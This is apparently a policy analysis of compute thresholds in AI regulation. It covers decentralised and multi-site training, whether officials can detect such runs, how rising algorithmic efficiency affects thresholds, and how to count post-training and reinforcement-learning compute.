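Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates often confuse distributed training, in which one organisation spreads a run over several sites it controls, with decentralised training, in which many parties contribute hardware over the internet. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a technical survey, makes a similar distinction between "organizational" and "community-driven" projects. American writers often call both kinds of training "decentralized", including Epoch AI in the titles of its two studies, so readers can easily apply a finding about one to the other mistakenly.

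Large companies spread their runs mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. The study places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. In 100 days, this network could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold in the American state laws.

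The plan works without DiLoCo. The sites exchange full gradients at every step, about once every five seconds. Each exchange takes less than a quarter of a second because the cables are used only for training and have enormous capacity. The exchanges add at most five days to the run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

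Some developers already spread training runs over more than one site. Kryś and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained in more than one data centre, although neither company has said how far apart the sites were. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft plans to connect its large AI sites in different regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for it. Each extra site needs its own permits and adds equipment that can fail.

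The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan draws 300 megawatts, nearly 14 times as much as the 16,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. An official would have no trouble finding 23 such sites, but would also have to realise that they were training the same model. The connection is fairly easy to spot if a single company owns the sites and has laid cables between them. It would be harder to spot if the company used DiLoCo over existing lines, since the sites would then look like any other collection of data centres with one owner. An official would be safest assuming that any of a company's sites could be used together, which makes the company's total capacity more informative than a map of its cables.

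### Runs over the public internet

Internet-based projects are much smaller. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines around the world, and its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model as the first of its kind with 10 billion parameters. Nous Research followed with the 40-billion-parameter Consilience. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) presented a run they called the largest so far. The table applies the formula C = 6 × N × D to these models and to the longest run in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments.

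| Run | Who supplied the chips | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Gap to 10^25 FLOP | Gap to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved contributors | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 170 times | 1,700 times |
| Consilience 40B | Approved contributors | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 35 times | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with suitable hardware | 72.7 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 times | 210 times |
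| Decoupled DiLoCo test | Google | 5 billion; 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 times | 3,300 times |

The Covenant-72B training run was open to anyone who could supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so its contributors used data-centre servers rather than home computers. Each contributor trained a copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes with the others. They sent only the largest changes, heavily rounded, which made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Each exchange for INTELLECT-1 had taken over eight minutes, although that model was only a seventh of the size.

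Because strangers could join, the organisers needed protection against useless or malicious contributions. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model's predictions and chose at most 20 per round. A blockchain tracked and rewarded the contributors. On average, about 17 contributions went into each round, and the whole run had at least 70 participants.

Covenant-72B performed about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Llama 2 scored 65.6. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues point out that differences in training data make these comparisons inexact. An ordinary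 data centre could have produced a model like Covenant-72B years earlier, but until 2026 it was doubtful whether loosely connected strangers could.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest internet-based runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had grown about fivefold. The largest internet-based runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, one of the largest models of the time. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because small companies will struggle to assemble enough chips and the largest companies have no reason to train over the internet.

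But the legal thresholds do not grow with the frontier. If the compute used in internet-based runs grows twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, it will reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP around spring 2027 and the American threshold of 10^26 around the end of 2027. The recent record suggests slower growth, of about fivefold a year, because Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and appeared 15 months later. At that rate, an internet-based run would reach the European threshold in early 2028 and the American one in mid-2029. All four dates are extrapolated from very few data points, but they are soon enough that the laws now in force will probably still apply.

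How far the growth can go depends on how much hardware people will contribute. Epoch AI compares AI projects with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, this network would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to reach the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Kryś and colleagues warn that the same machines would be less useful for AI, because simulating proteins is a very different task. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion. AI chips worth that much could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The large difference between the two estimates suggests that payment will attract more hardware than enthusiasm will. By mid-2025, start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by Kryś and colleagues' count, which is a lot for research but not for frontier training.

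### What an official can still see

The new methods affect company-owned sites and internet-based projects differently:

| Signal | Company joining its own sites | Internet-based run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each site | Still large for frontier training | Can be a single server |
| Power draw | Easy to see at each site | Lost among other users of electricity |
| Heavy traffic between sites | Present with an exchange at every step, weak with DiLoCo | Weak |
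| Regular exchanges | Present | Present, about every 21 minutes for Covenant-72B |
| Total number of chips | Same or somewhat higher | Same or higher, but with many owners |
| Money | Large purchases or rental bills | Payments to contributors |
| Staff | Large specialist teams | A small core team |

The rule that adds up parallel jobs only if they exchange enough data can miss a run that needs less traffic. In the earlier example, the cut-off was 750 terabytes, a thousandth of the traffic of a conventional run. With an exchange every 500 steps, the same run would produce about 1.5 petabytes, still above the cut-off. With the schedule and compression of Covenant-72B, it would produce about 340 terabytes, and the jobs would count as unrelated. An official could lower the cut-off tenfold, to 75 terabytes, but more innocent customers would then appear connected.

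The timing of the traffic is probably better evidence than the volume. Unrelated customers seldom exchange similar amounts of data at regular intervals for three months. But a cloud provider that sees only one side of the exchange cannot tell how many other sites are involved, so providers would have to compare records. Kryś and colleagues also think parallel jobs will be hard to find unless providers share information.

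Some tests from the previous section should still work. Each large site trains in steps and needs fast internal connections, so a provider can probably still classify its job as training. A power meter should also pick up the regular ripple in the site's power draw. But an official loses the evidence that two training jobs are related.

A scheme that looks for large jobs would have to become far more intrusive to notice the contributions of small sites. Training Covenant-72B took less than 10^24 FLOP in total, and each contributor supplied only a fraction of that. Even if one customer had trained the model in one place, it would not have reached the total that Seferis and Fist propose for a single job under a 10^26 rule.

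The total amount of compute is harder to disguise, because low-communication training does not reduce it. Someone still has to buy or rent the chips, and a widely spread run needs more of them. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. The need for chips is also the main argument for registering chips and clusters instead of waiting for a suspicious job to appear.

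Projects like Covenant-72B are run openly. The blockchain shows when contributors joined, the exchanges pass through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the developers published the finished model. An official could have followed the whole run from a desk. Intervening would have been harder. The official could have questioned Covenant AI, the company behind the project, or asked Cloudflare to block the exchanges, but many contributors are known only by a number on the blockchain.

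Kryś and colleagues worry about networks that have no such company. If the members coordinated the training among themselves, nobody would have the power to stop it, and it would be unclear who the law requires to report as the developer. No project worked this way by July 2025, though some start-ups were aiming for it. They have respectable reasons, since open networks could limit the power of a few large companies and let people train models on private data without handing it over. A regulator might therefore want such projects to exist, but with somebody responsible for them.

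### Parts that meet only at the end

The regular exchanges would also disappear if developers could train parts of a model separately and combine them once, after all were finished. Each site would then transfer only its finished part. For a 70-billion-parameter copy, that is 140 gigabytes, about the same as downloading a public model of that size.

One approach is to train several complete copies of a model on different data and average their parameters, which researchers call "souping". DiLoCo becomes souping if the whole of training is a single round. Douillard and colleagues describe a single exchange at the end as sub-optimal, and in their experiments the results got worse as the gaps between exchanges grew. The longest gap they tested was 2,000 steps, while a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Averaging works better when the copies have a lot in common, for example when they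 all start from the same trained model. But then somebody has already done much of the training in one place, where an official could have seen it.

Developers can also divide the model itself. A "mixture-of-experts" model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Epoch AI mentions two projects that put different experts on different machines, one from 2020 and one from 2025. This makes each machine's task smaller, but the machines still have to coordinate during training, because the model must learn which expert to use for which text.

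A more radical idea is to give each part of a model its own goal, so that it can learn without waiting for the rest. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers can divide training into such local goals, networks of small participants could train capable models on consumer hardware, and that this would undermine the bottleneck that compute governance relies on. But none of these works shows nearly independent training at anything like the scale of DiLoCo experiments, which have grown from 400 million to more than 70 billion parameters in under three years.

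If one customer trains all the parts of a model, officials can count the total computing power by adding up everything on the customer's bill, even when the jobs never exchange data. If several companies train the parts, officials would have to find the connection in contracts, payments or shared staff. Whoever combines the parts into the finished model must know where they came from, so officials can also ask them to keep records.

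### Whether this is already a policy problem

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was early to argue that know-your-customer rules with a compute threshold invite developers to keep each part of a run below it. It appeared in autumn 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI bill. The article says that OpenAI and other leading companies were unlikely to do this and that less familiar developers were a greater concern. It also says that nobody knew whether a run could combine data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Since then, the Covenant-72B run has combined computers with different owners, and Decoupled DiLoCo has combined different generations of Google's chips, both on a small scale.

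The newsletter predicted that the Commerce Department's draft rule for cloud providers would almost certainly become policy, which never happened. But the newsletter's objection applies to the export rule of November 2026, which counts facilities together if they are networked to share work. Officials will have to decide whether that includes two data centres that exchange data over the internet once an hour.

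*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that governments could still detect a run spread over many sites. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, however they distribute the work. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers know who rents large amounts of compute, so a programme for sharing this information among them could reveal a run split across several providers. Heim and Pilz also thought that anyone using many small sites would have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, and that the construction would be easy to notice.

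The argument about ownership is still strong, and Epoch AI's figures support it. The argument about cables is weaker now that Google has trained a model over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, though it may still hold for much larger models. The argument about sharing information describes what governments could do, but they have done very little of it. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues already considered progress on customer checks and workload monitoring too slow for the risk.

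Researchers also disagree about what the internet can support. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. In a later study, Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology and considered the shortage of chips the main obstacle. Transformer points out that reinforcement learning could make slow connections even less of a problem, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025) showed this with a 32-billion-parameter model. Erdil cautioned that this kind of training was still poorly understood.

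More recent work on governance tends to express more concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that officials can see large clusters "increasingly fragile" and says that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

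Much of the disagreement is about which developers matter. Heim and Pilz are right about the companies at the frontier, which are few, rich and easy to watch. But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP also applies to other developers, and internet-based projects could plausibly reach it by 2028. A government would need years to get cloud providers in several countries to compare their records, so it will be late if it waits for the first such run before starting. Epoch AI adds that enforcement through large data centres can't reach models small enough to train without them.

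How much this matters depends on what developers can do with a given amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in less than three years a run the size of Covenant-72B's will be able to produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^25 FLOP to train in 2026.

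## Adjusting the threshold as training becomes more efficient

Threefold a year is one of several estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. At the highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B's would match a 10^25 FLOP run of 2026 after about nine months of progress. Officials therefore have to lower a threshold as methods improve if they want it to keep covering models with the same abilities, but researchers disagree widely about how fast.

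### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It rises when developers find better model designs, data or training methods. If it triples in a year, training an equally capable model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later instead of 9 × 10^25. Developers can then reach the same capability without crossing a compute threshold. Better chips, by contrast, make each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold.

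The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI that covers models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. This was faster than progress in other kinds of software, but growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in models. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it focuses on pre-training and includes no models after 2023.

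Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with standard tests instead. Most tests soon become too easy to separate the best models, so the team first had to put old and new tests on one scale:

1. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They then fitted a capability figure to each model and a difficulty figure to each test, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent.
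2. They assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F, so that C = k × ln F + b. Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods.
3. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share their methods and data but differ in compute. The average was k = 0.168.
4. They calculated b for the most capable models at each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.

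If b rises by 0.297 a year and capability stays the same, k × ln F must fall by 0.297 a year. Since k is 0.168, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The weakest part of the calculation is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first Llama family implies a gain of five times a year, the second four times, and Llama 3.1 20 times. Ho and colleagues distrust the last figure but found no good reason to exclude it, so their range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine. They excluded models trained by distillation because the total would omit the compute used for the "teacher" model.

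Officials are usually interested in a slightly different quantity, the least compute anyone now needs to match an existing ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this directly. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing more advanced AI.) The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training.

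This measure is the closest to the purpose of a threshold, but it depends on a small number of models. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author accepted that xAI's Grok 3 strongly influenced some results, and preferred the median for that reason. Many commercial models are missing because outsiders have no good estimates of their compute. The author expects their absence to make the estimate too low, and also found steep falls at capability levels where Grok 3 does not affect the results.

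Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of only 1.6 times a year, but this assumes a fixed model size and a fixed amount of data, so it leaves out anything developers gain by changing either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February, compares three similar figures: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, which is based on text prediction; a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a threefold yearly rate derived from the falling price of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each figure reflects something different.

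### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Researchers usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. Together, the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. From other studies, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested reduced it by less than another factor of 10. The combined gain is less than 100-fold, while Ho's 2024 study implies a gain of 22,000-fold over the same years.

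Much of the difference disappeared when the 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared methods at several scales. It measured a 7.9-fold gain over LSTMs, an older type of network, for models trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and estimated a gain of about 3,360-fold for large runs. Most of the larger gain came from replacing LSTMs with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which accounts for a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining inventions contributed 2.6.

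Suppose, for example, that a result that took F operations with an old method takes F^0.9 with a new one. The new method then reduces the compute needed by a factor of F^0.1, which is about 40 if the old method needed 10^16 FLOP and about 400 if it needed 10^26.

If efficiency works this way, part of the yearly gain appeared only because developers moved to larger runs, where the newer methods save more. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team, suggests that growing compute may be responsible for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Small developers would then catch up more slowly than the averages imply. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips over a decade. A run at the European threshold is a billion times larger,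 so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at the scale the law covers.

Progress may also be uneven. If a single design change produced most of a decade's gain, the next few years could bring almost no improvement or another jump. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether the rate of progress they estimated depends on scale.

### A 10^26 threshold after two years

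To keep a threshold at the same level of ability, an official would lower it according to the formula

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

where T₀ is the threshold today, g the yearly gain in efficiency and t the number of years. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP. The last two columns use H100 chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The speed cut-off is the one that Seferis and Fist propose, below which a run would need at least three years to reach the threshold.

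| Yearly gain (g) | Threshold after two years | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Speed cut-off, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,300 | 1,000 |
| 3 (Ho) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 290 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 73 |
| 16 (MIRI, low) | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 110 | 10 |
| 60 (MIRI, high) | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 | Less than 1 |

The threshold for a threefold annual gain is 20 times higher than the one for a sixtyfold gain after one year, 400 times higher after two, and 8,000 times higher after three. If a legislature assumed the highest rate, the law would apply to a developer that used a single server for 100 days, and a cloud provider would have to look into every customer with one chip. If it assumed the lowest rate and the true gain turned out to be sixteenfold, the threshold would be 100 times too high.

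Legislatures should not write any of these rates into law as an automatic formula. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU can update its threshold but that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. This seems sensible, as long as someone does review the threshold. The paper also cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, because frontier runs keep growing. Before choosing a number, officials have to decide whether the law should stay focused on the largest models, which means raising the threshold over time, or on a fixed level of ability, which means lowering it.

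To tie the threshold to a fixed level of ability, governments could measure each year instead of extrapolating. They would choose a reference ability, find the training run that reached it with the least compute, and set the threshold somewhat below that amount. This would capture sudden jumps in efficiency, though only after they had happened. It requires reliable compute totals for recent models, which leading developers rarely publish.

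### Anthropic's disclosure about its own models

In a rare public disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, most of a leading developer's models that year were below the threshold in the three state laws. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under those laws if one of its models exceeded the threshold, but the models below it would not need their own transparency reports.

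McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. Including post-training or the compute used to produce training data can change a total a lot. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK has an independent technical way to verify such figures. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, since it wants a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the claim makes 10^26 look too high. The timing also matters for California, where *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November.

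David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models much higher, at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both men could be right, since McCandlish's claim covers only "most" Claude models, so one or two could be very large, and other companies may train larger ones. But Sacks opposes the lower threshold, so he too has a reason to favour his figure, and he offers no more detail than McCandlish does.

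Anthropic could afford larger runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting enough H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. If McCandlish is right, the company stayed below 10^26 by choice. It may have used better methods to make models cheaper, or used most of its compute for experiments, serving customers, or work not counted in its training totals.

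### Whether the leaders stay above a moving line

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency has both an access effect, which helps small developers catch up, and a performance effect, because developers with the most compute can use the same improved methods in larger runs. The largest developers will therefore probably still be the first to reach new and possibly dangerous abilities, which gives governments time to prepare before those abilities spread. On this view, falling compute requirements are less of a threat to compute thresholds, since the largest developers may stay above the threshold even as it changes.

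The figures from Ho and colleagues support the first part of the argument. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year without any increase in compute. A company that never bought more chips would therefore fall further behind the leaders every year, but it would still gain about 0.3 units a year and eventually reach any fixed level of capability.

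The warning time is the delay before a smaller developer can do what a leader has done. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute, the delay is 25 months if training efficiency grows threefold each year, 15 months if sixfold, ten months if 16-fold and less than seven months if 60-fold. The delay is longer if efficiency gains are smaller at small scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Seven months may be enough to test a new model and warn the relevant agencies, but it is hardly enough to pass a law.

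McCandlish's statement casts doubt on the other part of the argument, that the leaders will stay above the threshold. The American threshold has not moved, and most models from Anthropic, a leading company, were apparently below it. Pilz, Heim and Brown assume that leaders will use efficiency gains to build more capable models, but Anthropic could do that without making each run larger than 10^26 FLOP. A company can therefore lead in capability even if its latest model is missing from a list of the largest training runs.

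Lowering the threshold might fix this. A tenfold cut would cover every Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many there are without the compute totals. The statement does not refute the claim that leading developers reach new abilities first. A regulator already knows who those developers are, so it can use that claim without relying on the compute total of each release.

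### What a lower threshold would cost

A lower threshold covers more models, but the number covered is rising anyway. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of models covered by then. That seems manageable for an agency that mainly receives reports, especially since one company often produces several models.

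A draft federal bill from Anthropic would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he also argues that the rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily. He is right that a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time, since training on this scale gets cheaper each year. But his objection is weaker against laws like California's, whose revenue test spares small companies the expensive duties. With such a test, a legislature could lower the compute threshold without requiring every start-up to undergo an audit.

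The workload rises much faster for an official who has to look for undeclared runs. Declared models above 10^25 FLOP are expensive products with a known developer, and there may be a few hundred of them. The speed cut-off for a 10^25 rule already catches many more customers than that, and for a 10^24 rule it falls to about 27 chips, or four servers. Self-declaration can therefore remain workable at a lower threshold than detection can, but it covers only developers who declare.

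### When the requirement falls too far

Governments cannot keep lowering the threshold forever. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) imagines an international agreement to stop the training of catastrophically dangerous models. It would ban training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This would work only if training a dangerous model requires a cluster large enough to be monitored and every model below the threshold is harmless.

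As algorithms improve, developers can eventually train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower the threshold. Later, developers can train such a model on a cluster smaller than those governments monitor. Governments can then monitor smaller clusters, but each time they lower the minimum size, they have to monitor more owners and inspect more intrusively. Barnett writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible once a dangerous model could be trained on, for example, a single consumer graphics card.

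The date depends on the same disputed rate. The table assumes that somebody first trains a dangerous model with 10^26 FLOP and that chips do not improve afterwards. It shows how long it would take until training an equivalent model needed only 100 H100 chips for a year, or one consumer card performing 10^14 FLOP/s in practice for a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 100 H100 chips for a year | One consumer card for a year |
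|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 6 | 2 years and 5 months | 6 years |
| 16 | 1 year and 7 months | 3 years and 9 months |
| 60 | 1 year and 1 month | 2 years and 6 months |

The second column is more important for policy, since 100 chips fit into an ordinary server room. The third column is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the efficiency gains seen in large runs also apply to runs as small as about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which the scale experiments give reason to doubt. A consumer card also has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. The starting date is uncertain too, because nobody knows whether dangerous abilities will first appear at 10^26 FLOP or at some other amount.

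Barnett thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot make researchers forget a published method. He therefore considers restrictions on research that would make training more efficient, and thinks some would be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so inspectors could keep track of them and interview them regularly. This would give governments extraordinary powers over scientists, and it would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

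Barnett recommends starting now to track chips and develop monitoring technology, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He accepts that complete monitoring may be less relevant to rules based on legal liability or company reports. All four laws with a compute threshold are rules of this kind. A single undetected run could defeat the sort of ban Barnett describes, but a disclosure law that misses some small developers still produces information about the large ones.

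## Counting post-training, synthetic data and distillation

Even a large developer that wants to declare its compute honestly has to decide which computation belongs to which model. This was easy when almost all compute went into pre-training. Developers now also use a lot of it for reinforcement learning and for generating text with one model to train another. Laws differ in how they count this compute, so the same model can be above or below 10^26 FLOP depending on which law applies.

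### How a model learns from its own attempts

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as solving a mathematical problem or repairing a program. They repeat the same loop many times:

1. The model gets a batch of tasks and writes many attempts at each one.
2. A scorer grades the attempts. For mathematics and code, this can be a simple program that checks the answer. For essays it is usually another model, called a reward model.
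3. The training software works out which changes to the parameters would make the better attempts more likely, and applies them.
4. The software copies the updated model to the chips that write the attempts, and the next round begins.

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, as in pre-training. If the developer learns from every attempt, writing accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But many attempts are useless for learning. If all the attempts at a task fail, for example, there are no better ones to reinforce. A developer that learns from one attempt in ten spends 20 FLOP per parameter on writing for every 6 on learning, which makes writing 77 per cent of the total.

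Writing takes up even more of the chips' time, because a model writes one token after another and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Suppose the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed when the model is learning and 10 per cent when it is writing. Writing then takes 57 per cent of the time if the developer trains on every attempt, and 93 per cent if it trains on one in ten.

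### What the loop looks like from outside

During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks. This is inference, and it runs on the same kind of chips used to answer customers' questions. A provider that classifies workloads could therefore label most of a reinforcement learning run as inference and leave it out of the training total.

If the provider does include the run, it may get the total badly wrong. For example, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might use chips that average 10 per cent of their peak speed. An official who knows the chip-hours but assumes the 40 per cent typical of pre-training would arrive at 8 × 10^25, four times the true figure. In the earlier example, the same kind of guess about a pre-training run was off by only a quarter. Measuring how busy the chips are would reduce the error.

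A reinforcement learning run is also easier to spread over several sites because the chips that generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients with each other. They need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, and they send back text, which takes up little space. A copy of a model with 400 billion parameters is 800 gigabytes, so sending one to a site every hour requires a connection of about 1.8 Gbit/s. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues consider post-training particularly well suited to distributed and decentralised set-ups. Later tests suggested that their main example, INTELLECT-2, performed worse than the model it started from, although Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

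Training may also continue for months after release. A developer that spent 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and adds 8 × 10^24 every three months will pass 10^26 with the fourth update, a year after release. An official who stopped counting at release would miss this.

A large run would still be hard to overlook. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP spread over six months averages 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, slightly above the speed cut-off that Seferis and Fist propose for a 10^26 rule. If the chips ran at 10 per cent of their peak speed, the run would need about 13,000 H100s. The official would know that somebody was using these chips, but not whether the text they produced went to customers or back into training.

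Some signs might help distinguish chips serving customers from chips generating attempts for training. Customer requests arrive over the internet and drop at night. Chips generating training attempts can run at a steady rate around the clock with little outside traffic, and they receive a new copy of the model at fairly regular intervals. A provider could look for these repeated transfers, which are all the same size. But the pattern is less distinctive if the developer uses the same chips for customers during the day, and researchers would have to test it on real runs before officials could rely on it.

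### How large the share has become

Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. This began to change around September 2024 with "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer gets the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, with post-training unchanged at $2 million. The saving varies from test to test, and Epoch AI had limited data for the estimate.

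OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A ranking by training compute would therefore probably put GPT-4.5 higher, even if the compute totals were accurate. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors, and that doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, data and experiments than it could spare.

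Even this comparison depends on Epoch AI counting only the final training run. If Epoch AI also counted experiments, GPT-5 would probably have the larger total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. All of these figures are outside estimates.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that discloses more about its training than most of its competitors, reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, including work on an experimental predecessor. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3. For V3.2, released at the end of 2025, DeepSeek put post-training at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. These figures come from DeepSeek's own records, and no outsider is required to confirm them. They also measure chip time and cost, so post-training's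 share of operations could be smaller.

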